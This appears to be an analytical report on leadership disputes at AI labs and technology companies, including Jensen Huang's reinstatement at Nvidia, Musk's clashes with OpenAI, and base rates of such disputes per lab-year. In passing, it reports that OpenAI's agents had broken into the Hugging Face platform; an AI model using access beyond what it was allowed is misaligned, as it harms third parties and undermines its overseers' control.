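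The directors instead emphasised a series of meetings with Huang, which they said had satisfied them about his candour and his ability to lead. They mentioned the government only as the source of "input" that made them confident his return posed no national security risk. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO following unanimous vote by company board* quotes the announcement.

The timing supports Trump's version. The petition, the letter and Huang's offer were public by 17 November, and the board still refused him that day and the next. It changed course after the shares fell on Friday and the White House campaigned over the weekend. Those two pressures are hard to separate, because the falling market was one reason Trump acted. Lucian Bebchuk, who directs Harvard Law School's corporate governance programme, attributed the pressure on the directors to both. He also noted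 that they had not explained why they now trusted a man who had not been candid with them earlier. Government officials could reassure the board about espionage, but they could not vouch for Huang's honesty towards its directors.

The assurance about espionage was also questionable. Trump said that the attorney general's office had done "a very thorough investigation" and "exonerated" Huang. But Huang later told House committees that federal investigators had questioned nobody at Nvidia about his situation, according to Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat quoted in ABC News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang faces a widening probe as livid lawmakers demand answers* (2026). If Meeks relayed this correctly, the investigation could hardly have been thorough.

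CNN reported that the available intelligence did not establish that Alice Huang was a spy, the Justice Department had reached no conclusion, and China denied the allegation.

### What the return left open

The board's independent investigation of Huang continued, and he promised to cooperate. Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney, and the law firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz were running it for a committee of independent directors. Mint's *End of the road for Jensen Huang* reported in mid-November that it would probably take four to six weeks, which would mean finishing in December. By then the directors had already reinstated Huang. R.J. Bannister of Farient Advisors, which advises companies on pay and succession, asked whether they would remove him again if the findings were bad, or whether his return had already settled that question.

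The board announced a new National Security and Export Control Committee on 17 November, when it was still refusing to bring Huang back, although some reports presented the committee as part of the deal for his return. Nvidia also said on 23 November that it was recruiting a chief compliance officer, who would report to a board committee, according to Business Today's *NVIDIA reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after board review*.

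Several outside inquiries were already under way:

- California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had served a subpoena on 19 November. He wanted to know whether Nvidia's chips or confidential information had reached China and what the company had told investors. His office said on the day of Huang's return that those questions remained open, Observer reported.
- Three House committees had arranged on 17 November to interview Huang and Teter.
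- The FBI and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, were investigating, according to The Irish Times.
- The Justice Department had a criminal investigation into Megaspeed. On the day Huang returned, the Commerce Department also put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist.

Jones stayed on as chair, so Huang returned to work under the person who had publicly accused him of a lack of candour. A person familiar with Nvidia's leadership told Bloomberg that the directors could be vulnerable if Huang retaliated, especially after the investigations ended. At OpenAI, by contrast, most of the directors who had fired Altman left as part of the settlement.

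### The first two weeks back

Huang returned to cheering employees, but within days the credit-rating agency S&P Global placed Nvidia's AA rating under review for a possible downgrade, citing management and governance risk.

On Tuesday 1 December, House members questioned Jensen Huang under oath for about 12 hours behind closed doors. He said he did not believe that Alice Huang was a Chinese agent or that he had given her sensitive information. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee, complained of "willful blindness" and said that Jensen Huang had repeatedly answered that he did not know or could not recall. Teter testified the next day and contradicted him, according to lawmakers quoted in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Teter also told them that Alice Huang had asked Jensen Huang for a job handling Nvidia's government relations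 in China. Meeks said that Jensen Huang had not mentioned this.

The Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang in public on Thursday 3 December. He acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but denied that Nvidia had knowingly sold restricted chips to anyone diverting them. He admitted that he had not told the board about the relationship with Alice Huang. Republicans were as hostile as Democrats. Associated Press' *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026) reported that the committee's Republican chair, Tim Scott, was willing to subpoena Nvidia's directors. A subpoena could force them to explain the reinstatement under oath.

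When senators also asked about Trump's motives, Huang said he did not think Trump expected anything in return, and that the president had called him twice after the resignation to ask about his family, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*. Trump had said earlier that he and Huang discussed the reinstatement on 22 November.

Trump's support seemed to waver that evening. He told *The New York Times* that Huang should stay but that he could "very easily" change his mind, ZDFheute's *Trump rückt von Nvidia-Chef Huang ab* reported. On Friday he was firm again, saying that he had seen "nothing criminal" and nothing that would make Huang leave, and that he wanted the hearings to end, according to The Korea Times' *Trump backs Nvidia's Jensen Huang despite bipartisan grilling* (2026).

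After the stock market closed on Friday 4 December, Nvidia notified the SEC that it could not file its full quarterly report on time, which had happened only once before, in 2006. It disclosed "material weaknesses" in its financial controls, meaning gaps that could let a major accounting error go unnoticed. It attributed them partly to senior managers who had set the wrong tone and had not reported their relationships as company policy required. Nvidia said the weaknesses had caused no errors in its published accounts.

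The notice also showed that the board's investigation had widened since November, when the board announced an inquiry into foreign targeting of Huang. CBS News' *Nvidia delays SEC quarterly report as it investigates "material weaknesses"* lists among its subjects whether Huang's affair with Alice Huang had broken the law or company policy, and whether he had broken the rules on relationships with several employees. The investigation also covered a former head of sales, Ajay Puri, and possible breaches of export controls.

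Nvidia's shares closed that day at $138.81, down 7.8 per cent, and had now lost about two thirds of their gain from the day Huang came back. The disclosures cannot have caused the fall, because the notice came after the close, according to AskTraders' *Nvidia Delays Quarterly Report as CEO Probe Exposes Weak Controls*. Semafor had reported that morning that the filing would be late, but investors were also reacting to a report of stalled revenue at OpenAI, and other chip companies' shares fell sharply too. Nvidia's shares fell nearly 4 per cent more in after-hours trading, which is a better guide to how investors reacted to the notice.

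The same day, Energy Secretary Chris Wright confirmed that the government had revoked Huang's security clearance when he resigned, and said there were no plans to restore it. The clearance had let Nvidia help design computers for the department's laboratories. Revoking it when he left may have been routine, but leaving it revoked after his return fits poorly with the administration's assurance that he posed no risk.

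Nvidia expected to file its delayed quarterly report by 9 December, and Huang was due at a closed hearing of the House Intelligence Committee on 10 December, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Delays Quarterly SEC Filing, Flags Material Control Weaknesses*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department oversees chip exports, was to face questions on 17 December. Meeks, in line to chair the House Foreign Affairs Committee once Democrats took control in January, planned to question Lutnick again along with Secretary of State Marco Rubio.

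### How serious is the recurrence so far?

Most of this trouble is part of the original dispute. The House interview does not count as a recurrence, because the committees had arranged it before Huang's return. The board's investigation had also begun by then, and its wider scope delays full settlement but is not a new event. The falling share price and late filing are warning signs, but neither fits any of the three grades.

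The Senate hearing is harder to classify. It partly continued months of questions about chip smuggling, but senators also examined how Huang got his job back, which was a new subject. The hearing therefore counts as renewed strain, on day 10, though a stricter reader could record no recurrence yet.

Huang had faced no renewed challenge by 4 December, as no director or large shareholder had again publicly called for him to go. International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Plunges Nearly 8% on Report of Delayed SEC Filing* cites a Reuters report that the board was not planning sweeping changes. Trump has no more power to remove Huang than the senators do, so even a demand from him for Huang's resignation would not count as a renewed challenge. It would still be alarming for Huang, because Trump's support did so much to bring him back.

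Observers disagreed about Huang's prospects. AFP judged that he looked set to survive (*Trump defends Nvidia's Huang after Senate bashing*, The New Indian Express). Jacob Bourne of the research firm Emarketer said lawmakers were casting doubt on the "durability" of his return (quoted in *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*, CBS News). Prediction markets put the chance that he would have to step down again by March at about one in three, according to *Nvidia Aktie* (2026).

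The case is censored because the investigations were still open on 4 December and Huang had been back for only 11 days. The absence of a second exit by then is very weak evidence that he will last.

| Case | First public act | Decision date | Days | Who prevailed | Date of full settlement | Grade and day of any recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, Jensen Huang | 12 November 2026 | 23 November 2026 | 11 | Chief executive | Open (22+ days at 4 December 2026) | Renewed strain, day 10 (Senate hearing); no renewed challenge or second exit by day 11 |

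## Disputes at other times and other AI labs, and who can remove their leaders

Unusually, Altman and Huang both got their jobs back. In the other leadership disputes at AI labs, the losing side left or gave up, and outsiders mostly heard about the fight after it was over.

### Musk's two attempts to control OpenAI

OpenAI's first leadership dispute happened in private. In 2017 Elon Musk was co-chair of the nonprofit and its biggest donor. That summer he and the other founders agreed they needed a for-profit company to raise money for computing power, and spent about six weeks negotiating over who would control it. According to a timeline from OpenAI (2024), Musk wanted to be chief executive, own a majority of the shares and have absolute control.

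The size of the stake Musk wanted is less certain. In September of that year, Shivon Zilis, his go-between with the lab, wrote that he seemed set on 50 to 60 per cent. Altman recalled in court in 2026 that Musk had once demanded 90 per cent, according to CNA's *Key moments in the Musk vs OpenAI trial*. Both may be right, but Zilis wrote her message as the talks were failing, so it is better evidence of what ended them. Musk also described his control as temporary, saying in an email quoted by NBC Bay Area that it would "change quickly" once the board had 12 to 16 members.

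The other founders turned Musk down in September 2017, and he replied that "discussions are over". He later asked, through Zilis, for two more board seats, and then proposed merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla. In November his co-founders considered removing him from the board. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reprints a diary entry in which Brockman wrote that "we want him out". Sutskever thought removing Musk would be wrong, and they did not do it. Musk resigned in February 2018, convinced OpenAI could not raise enough money.

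OpenAI announced Musk's departure on 20 February, saying it would avoid a conflict of interest with Tesla's own AI work. Outsiders could not have known about the fight over control, but the case belongs on the list because the participants have since described it in detail and under oath. Its time to decision is 0 days because the public learned of his exit and the outcome together, although the private quarrel had lasted about five months. OpenAI released these documents while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, to show that he cared more about control than charity. But the founders wrote the messages during the dispute, and Brockman's diary reflects badly on OpenAI.

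Musk tried again from outside OpenAI seven years later. On 10 February 2025, a consortium led by his AI company, xAI, offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The board rejected the offer four days later, on 14 February. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, testified that the offer had surprised him because Musk was suing to stop profit-seekers from taking over the charity. The bid was not a renewed challenge to Altman, because Musk had no vote at OpenAI.

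Musk's lawsuit does not get its own row in the list, because it already counts as renewed strain after Altman's return.

### Founders who left without a public fight

The largest walkout in OpenAI's history before 2023 led to the founding of Anthropic. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president for research, had written most of OpenAI's charter, which commits it to developing AI safely. He and six colleagues left because they wanted to put more weight on safety. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* dates their exit to 2020 and Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* dates it to 2021, probably because OpenAI announced Amodei's departure on 29 December 2020 and others followed.

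This case is not counted because, although the group disagreed with OpenAI's leaders, none of them publicly tried to replace Altman or take control. Leaving was arguably more effective, since Anthropic grew into OpenAI's main competitor.

H Company, a Paris start-up building AI agents, is a similar case on a smaller scale. It raised $220 million in May 2024, and three of its five founders left that August over what the company called operational and business disagreements. Its chief executive, Charles Kantor, stayed. H Company is also excluded because there is no public evidence that the founders disagreed over who was in charge, though business disagreements between founders can easily include that.

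### Stability AI, 2023 to 2024

Emad Mostaque founded Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. In October 2023 the investment firm Coatue wrote to the company's management calling on him to resign. Bloomberg revealed the letter on 29 November. Mostaque resigned as chief executive and left the board on 23 March 2024, saying he wanted to work on decentralised AI. Two executives took over as interim co-chief executives, and the company announced a permanent successor and new investors on 25 June.

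Mostaque was almost certainly forced out. A large investor had asked for him to leave. He also left at once, gave up his board seat and had no permanent successor ready, which are typical signs of pressure.

The dispute's length is harder to determine. Coatue's demand was private, and press reports alone do not count as the start of a dispute, so the strict count is 0 days. Counting from Bloomberg's story would give 115 days. The longer figure would have been more useful to a forecaster who read that story in November, because it measures how long the uncertainty would last.

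### Thinking Machines Lab, January 2026

Mira Murati, who was interim chief executive during OpenAI's 2023 crisis, started Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 and hired many OpenAI researchers, including her chief technology officer, Barret Zoph. Hindustan Times' *The Messy Human Drama* carries a *Wall Street Journal* account of how they fell out. Murati learned in mid-2025 of Zoph's relationship with a colleague, reduced his managerial duties when he returned from a break in July, and complained for months about his productivity. Zoph said technical managers often go back to hands-on work for a time.

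On Monday 12 January 2026, Murati arrived for what she thought was a private meeting with Zoph and found him with another co-founder, Luke Metz, and a third employee, Sam Schoenholz. They told her they disagreed with the company's direction and might leave, and they asked her to give Zoph the final say over technical decisions. She fired Zoph on Wednesday. Less than an hour after she announced it, OpenAI said it was hiring all three. The Independent's *Co-founder of $12 billion AI startup fired* confirms that the firing was on 14 January.

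They disagree about why she fired him. Murati told staff there had been problems with his performance, trust and conduct. Zoph said the company dismissed him only after learning that he was leaving, and that it had never cited performance or conduct to him as a reason.

It is also less clear that this was a real bid for control, because Zoph had contacted Altman in October about returning to OpenAI, and the three had been talking to both OpenAI and Meta for weeks. They may have expected Murati to refuse. But they did ask for control of the decisions that matter most at a research lab, so the case narrowly qualifies. Murati won, but half of the six founders had left within a year of the company's start, including one who had gone to Meta earlier.

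The confrontation lasted two days in private. The time to decision is 0 days, because the public heard nothing until the firing.

### Labs with no qualifying dispute

Safe Superintelligence, the lab Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, changed chief executives in mid-2025, when Daniel Gross left for Meta and Sutskever took over. There was no sign that anyone had pushed Gross out.

About half of xAI's founding team had left by early 2026, but none of them openly contested Musk's position. At Meta, chief AI scientist Yann LeCun disagreed with the company's technical direction. He left to start his own company in late 2025, after Meta had put a new team under Alexandr Wang in charge of its most ambitious AI work. That dispute was about research and rank within one division, and it did not threaten Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta.

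The nearest case to a leadership dispute at a Chinese lab is at Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi chatbot. In November 2024, investors in founder Yang Zhilin's earlier company took him to arbitration over how he had left it to start Moonshot. They did not try to take Moonshot from him. DeepSeek has had no known fight over its leadership. But private Chinese companies disclose little, so a quiet removal could easily go unnoticed.

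### Three borderline events of 2026

Demis Hassabis's change of job is the hardest of these to classify. On 5 August Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. He became its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations.

Google had reasons to want a change. A new version of its Gemini model, planned for June, was still unreleased, and prominent researchers had been leaving. Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026) reported that Google's shares fell 4 per cent that day. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, also linked the restructuring to the delays and exits. These problems don't prove that Google pressured Hassabis, and neither Semafor nor Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is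 stepping down* (2026) reported that anyone had forced him out. He gained a senior post at Alphabet, kept his job running the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs, and had a successor ready.

The move is therefore excluded for now. Companies sometimes promote a leader to spare embarrassment, as Occidental Petroleum did with Ray Irani. The move would be included if a credible account emerged that Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had insisted on it.

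The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, whom the company accused of mishandling sensitive information. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside group investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. He said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager, said the reason given to her was her access to an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting work and had asked the company to remove it. Mikita Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

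In their four-page letter of 8 October, they asked OpenAI to keep its models' behaviour open to monitoring, keep working with outside auditors and protect open disagreement. They did not ask for Altman to leave. Wang came closest to calling for a revolt when she urged employees to "take a stand" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). If hundreds of staff had responded by demanding new leadership, the case would have counted as a leadership dispute from that day. They did not, so it remains a staff dispute.

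Some OpenAI shareholders privately questioned whether Altman should take the company public and suggested Taylor as a successor, according to an April 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in Mint's *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line*. Taylor publicly backed Altman. Private talk like this is an early warning of a dispute or renewed challenge, but does not count as either.

### The case list

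No removed leader got their job back in these disputes, so the last column shows whether each case counts instead of listing any recurrence.

| Case | First public act | Decision date | Days | Who prevailed | Date of full settlement | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Musk's break | 20 February 2018 | 20 February 2018 | 0 | The other founders | Open if Musk's lawsuit is included, otherwise the same day | Yes |
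| OpenAI, exit of Anthropic's founders | 29 December 2020 | 29 December 2020 | 0 | Chief executive | Same day | No |
| Stability AI, Emad Mostaque | 23 March 2024 | 23 March 2024 | 0 | Investors | 25 June 2024 (day 94) | Yes |
| H Company | August 2024 | August 2024 | 0 | Chief executive | Same month | No |
| OpenAI, Musk's bid | 10 February 2025 | 14 February 2025 | 4 | OpenAI's board | Open (OpenAI's counterclaims) | Yes |
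| Thinking Machines Lab, Barret Zoph | 14 January 2026 | 14 January 2026 | 0 | Chief executive | Same day, barring an unreported lawsuit | Yes |

People ask how long a dispute will last only when it is public and still undecided, so cases that ended on the day they became public can't help answer that question. Among the AI disputes, only Altman's removal (4 days), Huang's removal (11 days) and Musk's bid for OpenAI (4 days) can. The zero-day cases are still useful for estimating how often disputes arise and who wins them.

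### How often disputes arise

The natural unit is the lab-year, one lab existing for one year. The table counts each lab from its founding to early December 2026. For Meta, the count starts with the research unit set up in December 2013. Nvidia is left out because it is not a lab.

| Lab | Counted from | Lab-years | Qualifying disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | 16.0 | 0 |
| Meta's AI unit | December 2013 | 13.0 | 0 |
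| OpenAI | December 2015 | 11.0 | 3 |
| Stability AI | 2019 | 7.0 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 2021 | 5.9 | 0 |
| xAI | March 2023 | 3.7 | 0 |
| Moonshot AI | March 2023 | 3.7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | 3.4 | 0 |
| H Company | 2024 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | 1.8 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **70.8** | **5** |

Five disputes in 70.8 lab-years is a rate of about 7 per cent a year for each lab. At that rate, five labs together would have a dispute roughly once every three years.

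With only five disputes, chance could strongly affect the estimated rate. A standard way to allow for this is to assume that disputes arrive at random at a constant rate (a Poisson process). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the expected number of disputes is then 1.62 to 11.67. Dividing by 70.8 gives 2.3 to 16.5 per cent a year.

The true uncertainty is wider, because the disputes are not independent. Three of the five happened at OpenAI, and Musk was behind two of those. OpenAI's rate is 27 per cent a year, while the other ten labs together had two disputes in 59.8 lab-years, or 3 per cent a year. Eleven years are too few to tell whether OpenAI is unusually prone to these disputes or has had bad luck. It is more likely to be unusually prone, because it has combined a nonprofit board, large outside investors and founders who disagreed about its purpose.

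The choice of labs also affects the rate. Stability AI and Thinking Machines are on the list partly because their disputes made news, while many quiet start-ups of similar size are missing, which pushes the rate up. Using only the five leading labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) avoids most of that problem and gives three disputes in 49.6 lab-years, or 6 per cent a year. Disputes that stayed private are also missing, which pushes the rate down. The 2017 quarrel at OpenAI would be missing too if the company and Musk had not ended up in court.

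Changing the definition of a dispute changes the rate further. Counting only attempts to remove a sitting chief executive leaves two cases, Altman and Mostaque, and lowers the rate to just under 3 per cent. Adding Anthropic's founders, H Company and Hassabis to the original five cases raises it to 11 per cent.

Two other adjustments matter more for forecasting. Google DeepMind spent most of its years, and Meta's AI unit all of its years, inside a large company that could replace its leader without a public fight. Without those two labs, the rate is 12 per cent a year. Four of the five disputes came after the start of 2023, once AI companies had become enormously valuable. The labs accumulated about 37.5 lab-years in that period, so the recent rate is about 11 per cent. For an independent lab today, 10 per cent a year is therefore a more realistic starting point than 7, with the estimate moving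 up or down depending on who can remove the leader.

### OpenAI: the board could do it again

OpenAI's directors can still remove Altman as chief executive, as they did in 2023. He has no direct stake in OpenAI, so he has no votes of his own to use against removal.

The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors, is unlikely to fight with the company's board, because many of the same people sit on both boards. Ellen Aprill of Loyola Law School worries that this overlap could weaken the foundation as a check on the business (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). But Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, serves only on the foundation's board, and the safety researcher Paul Christiano joined that board in September 2026 with a non-voting seat on the company's.

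Kolter's committee makes a dispute about safety less likely to become one about Altman's job. The committee can halt a model's release under OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Directors alarmed by a product could therefore stop it without dismissing the chief executive. This power would not help if they stopped believing what he told them, which was the problem in 2023.

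In July 2026, OpenAI added two bank chiefs to its boards, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, ahead of a possible stock-market listing in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Directors with that background would probably consult investors and choose a successor before removing a leader, which the 2023 board did not do.

A repeat is therefore possible but would probably look different. The most likely version is a negotiated handover around the listing, with investors pressing for it in private and Taylor or Brockman taking over. Altman's outside investments could trigger it. Mint reported that he recently asked OpenAI to lead a funding round for Helion, a nuclear-fusion company in which he is one of the largest investors. A listed company's shareholders would have less patience with such requests.

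### Anthropic: two powers that could collide

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and can remove them. The founders choose the other three through a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the vote. Investors who bought shares when the company listed on 19 November 2026 hold the remaining 49.9 per cent.

On paper, then, the trust's four directors could dismiss Dario Amodei much as OpenAI's board dismissed Altman.

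Anthropic has tended to play this down. After Altman's firing, its general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen there, according to Time. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* quoted a spokesperson as saying that the trust could not remove the chief executive. Both spoke when the trust elected only one of five directors. The trust itself still cannot remove the chief executive, but the directors it elects now can. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had advised Anthropic on the trust's design, said at the time that she could imagine a repeat, and the case for her view is stronger now.

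Anthropic's situation differs from OpenAI's in 2023, though. OpenAI's directors had no duty to protect investors' returns, but Anthropic's must balance those returns against the company's public mission. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi's close reading of the company's stock-market filing, concludes that the founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust. Employees hold a special class of share for such votes, in numbers that depend largely on how much of their ordinary stock they have pledged to charity. Anthropic's staff could therefore vote in a dispute, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to quit to get their way.

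The founders can use this power only if a majority of them agree. Each has one vote on how to cast the Class F share, so Amodei and his sister Daniela, the president and board chair, need at least two others. If there is no majority, the share follows the split among public shareholders, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A quarrel that prevented a majority would thus give outside investors the deciding vote on three board seats. All seven founders have stayed together since leaving OpenAI, which is reassuring but is little evidence of how they would behave if a board asked one of them to leave.

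The most likely dispute is between the founders and the trust's directors over whether to release a powerful model. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker he had seen no explicit requirement that the board make that decision. The dispute could begin when the trust replaces a director, well before anyone tries to remove Amodei.

The balance will shift as founders leave, because the Class F share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date. Reuters reported that directors will serve staggered three-year terms after the Class F share disappears. Staggered terms make it slower for outsiders to take over a board.

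### Google DeepMind and Meta: decided from above

Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai, who can replace him without consulting an independent board, so a board dismissal like OpenAI's in November 2023 cannot happen inside the division. It could happen at Alphabet, whose directors can dismiss Pichai, but Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of Alphabet's votes and could replace the directors.

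Conflict at DeepMind is more likely to show up as reorganisations and departures. When Hassabis changed jobs, Alphabet's previous chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with several colleagues to start Discovery Loop, a company building AI that improves itself. Google invested in it and will supply its computing power. Researchers who can leave with that kind of backing have little reason to fight for the top job.

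Zuckerberg controls Meta with about 60 per cent of the votes. The directors could formally dismiss him, but he could probably reverse a surprise firing quickly by replacing them and having the new board reappoint him. Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, has no such protection and keeps his job for as long as Zuckerberg wants him there.

Shareholders have little chance of changing this. For years activists raised children's safety at Meta's annual meetings without success. In August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue, according to The Straits Times. Courts and regulators can evidently make Meta change its behavior, but they have not threatened Zuckerberg's job.

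### xAI: only Musk can remove Musk

xAI is now part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, where he is chief executive and chair. Wang and Binnie (2026), in *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows*, quote a provision that he can lose these posts only by a vote of the Class B shareholders. Their shares carry ten votes each, and Musk holds about 94 per cent of them. With his other shares he controls roughly 85 per cent of all votes, according to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*.

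This goes further than Zuckerberg's control of Meta. Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard told Wang and Binnie that such a provision is uncommon. SpaceX's directors cannot even begin the process of removing its leader. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that the company is incorporated in Texas, so Delaware's rules do not apply. Shareholders must together hold at least 3 per cent of the stock to sue, and they must use arbitration instead of a class action.

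At Tesla, by contrast, Musk told investors in July 2025 that he wanted more influence, but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy".

A repeat of November 2023 is therefore impossible at xAI without Musk's consent. Staff can still leave, and many have. The government, a large SpaceX customer, could also apply pressure, but officials would have to persuade Musk himself because they have no board to press to act against him.

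## How long leadership fights lasted at other technology companies

Only three of the AI disputes stayed public and undecided for more than a day, and all three ended within 11 days. But one leadership fight at another technology company lasted almost two years.

The seven companies here are Apple, Yahoo, Uber, WeWork, Twitter, Arm China and Intel. None removed a leader and reinstated the same person within 24 months. They were chosen to include both short and long fights, so they are more useful for explaining why length varies than for estimating the average length.

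### Fights that ended within two weeks

Yahoo's 2012 fight is the easiest one to put dates on. Third Point, a hedge fund that owned 5.8 per cent of the company, had been campaigning for change since September 2011. On 3 May 2012 it published a letter saying that Scott Thompson, the new chief executive, did not have the computer science degree listed in Yahoo's filings. His college did not award such degrees until four years after he graduated. Third Point (2012) asked for an independent investigation and told the directors they might have to decide whether he should stay. Yahoo at first called the mistake an "inadvertent error", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Third Point cites errors in college bios of Yahoo CEO, director*.

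Only the board could dismiss Thompson, but Third Point had nominated four candidates for the board and could ask shareholders to vote out the directors who protected him. Third Point's *Schedule 13D* (2012) records that Yahoo contacted the fund on 11 May to discuss a settlement and told it that Thompson was resigning. Yahoo and Third Point announced the settlement on 13 May, 10 days after the letter.

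The agreement settled almost everything. According to Yahoo's *Form 8-K* (2012), Thompson left without severance pay, five directors resigned and Third Point got three board seats, which its candidates were to take up on 16 May. Yahoo and Thompson gave up most legal claims against each other, and Yahoo and Third Point did the same for claims over the campaign. The dispute therefore took 13 days to settle fully. Yahoo still needed a permanent chief executive, but Thompson was no longer fighting for the job.

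Intel's dispute in August 2025 was shorter still, although President Trump, who started it, had no vote at the company. On 7 August he wrote that Lip-Bu Tan, chief executive since March, was "highly CONFLICTED and must resign, immediately". Senator Tom Cotton had just written to Intel's chair to ask about Tan's investments in Chinese companies and his years running Cadence, which makes chip-design software. SiliconANGLE's *Trump calls on Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan to step down* (2025) puts Cotton's letter hours before Trump's post, while Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump accuses Intel CEO of being ‘highly conflicted,’ demands resignation*, puts it earlier in the week. Either way, the count starts with Trump's post, because he demanded Tan's resignation while Cotton had only asked for information.

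Trump, rather than Intel's board, ended the dispute on 11 August, when he met Tan at the White House and dropped the demand. Woodhouse (2025), in *Trump says Intel CEO has ‘amazing story,’ sets Cabinet talks*, reported that Tan would hold further talks with Cabinet members. It was still unclear whether Tan had sold the investments that worried Cotton, but nobody is known to have sued over the demand. Both the decision and the full settlement therefore took 4 days.

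The challenger at Twitter was Elliott Management, an investment firm that buys stakes in companies and presses them to change. It had acquired about 4 per cent of Twitter's stock. Tubefilter (2020) reported that Elliott objected to Jack Dorsey running the payments company Square at the same time as Twitter, and to his plan to move to Africa. Elliott was reportedly preparing to nominate four directors and remove him.

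Twitter's board settled with Elliott on 9 March 2020, before any shareholder vote. Dorsey kept his job, and Elliott and the private equity firm Silver Lake each got a board seat. The company also agreed to find a third new director, and Silver Lake invested $1 billion. According to Twitter (2020), the board set up a committee to evaluate the company's leadership, which left Dorsey's future open.

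Elliott had made its case to Twitter in private, so the strict time to decision is 0 days, as at Stability AI. However, the first press reports had appeared a little under two weeks before the decision.

The length of the dispute at WeWork, the office-rental company that Adam Neumann co-founded, also depends on when the count starts. WeWork's plan to sell shares to the public had just collapsed. On Sunday 22 September 2019, reporters learned that some directors wanted Neumann out and that Masayoshi Son, the founder of WeWork's largest investor, SoftBank, agreed with them (Los Angeles Times, 2019). Neumann resigned that Tuesday, so the dispute lasted 0 days on the strict count and 2 days from the first reports. Calcalist's *As Tensions Come to a Head, Adam Neumann Steps Down* counts six weeks of turmoil, starting with the attempt to go public.

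Neumann controlled a majority of WeWork's votes, so he could have resisted. But he agreed to reduce his votes per share from 10 to 3, which ended his control, GlobeSt (2019) reported. In return, he received nearly $200 million, and SoftBank promised to buy up to $3 billion of WeWork shares, including about $970 million of his.

SoftBank abandoned that purchase in April 2020, saying WeWork had not met the conditions. A committee of WeWork's board sued, and Neumann then sued too, according to Axios' *Ex-WeWork CEO Adam Neumann and SoftBank near settlement* (2021). They settled on 26 February 2021, six days before the trial was due. Los Angeles Times' *SoftBank settles WeWork lawsuit, leaving embattled co-founder with windfall* (2021) reported that Neumann would sell about $480 million of stock, roughly half the original amount. WeWork changed its chief executive within days of the first reports,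 but a full settlement took 521 days.

Apple's 1985 leadership fight ended before the public heard of it. Steve Jobs was Apple's chairman and largest shareholder, with 11.3 per cent, and he also ran the Macintosh computer division, so he was both the boss and a subordinate of John Sculley, the chief executive. Macintosh sales were poor, and on 11 April the board decided that Jobs should give up the division but set no date.

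*Behind the Fall of Steve Jobs* (Uttal, 1985) reconstructs the fight between Jobs and John Sculley at Apple from anonymous interviews. On 23 May, Jobs told his senior staff that Sculley wanted him out, and the staff proposed winning over the directors one by one. Sculley found out almost immediately and confronted Jobs the next morning. One director had already told Jobs that the board backed Sculley. On 28 May, Sculley told Jobs by phone that he would have no operating role. Apple announced this on 31 May, so the attempted coup lasted eight days, none of them in public.

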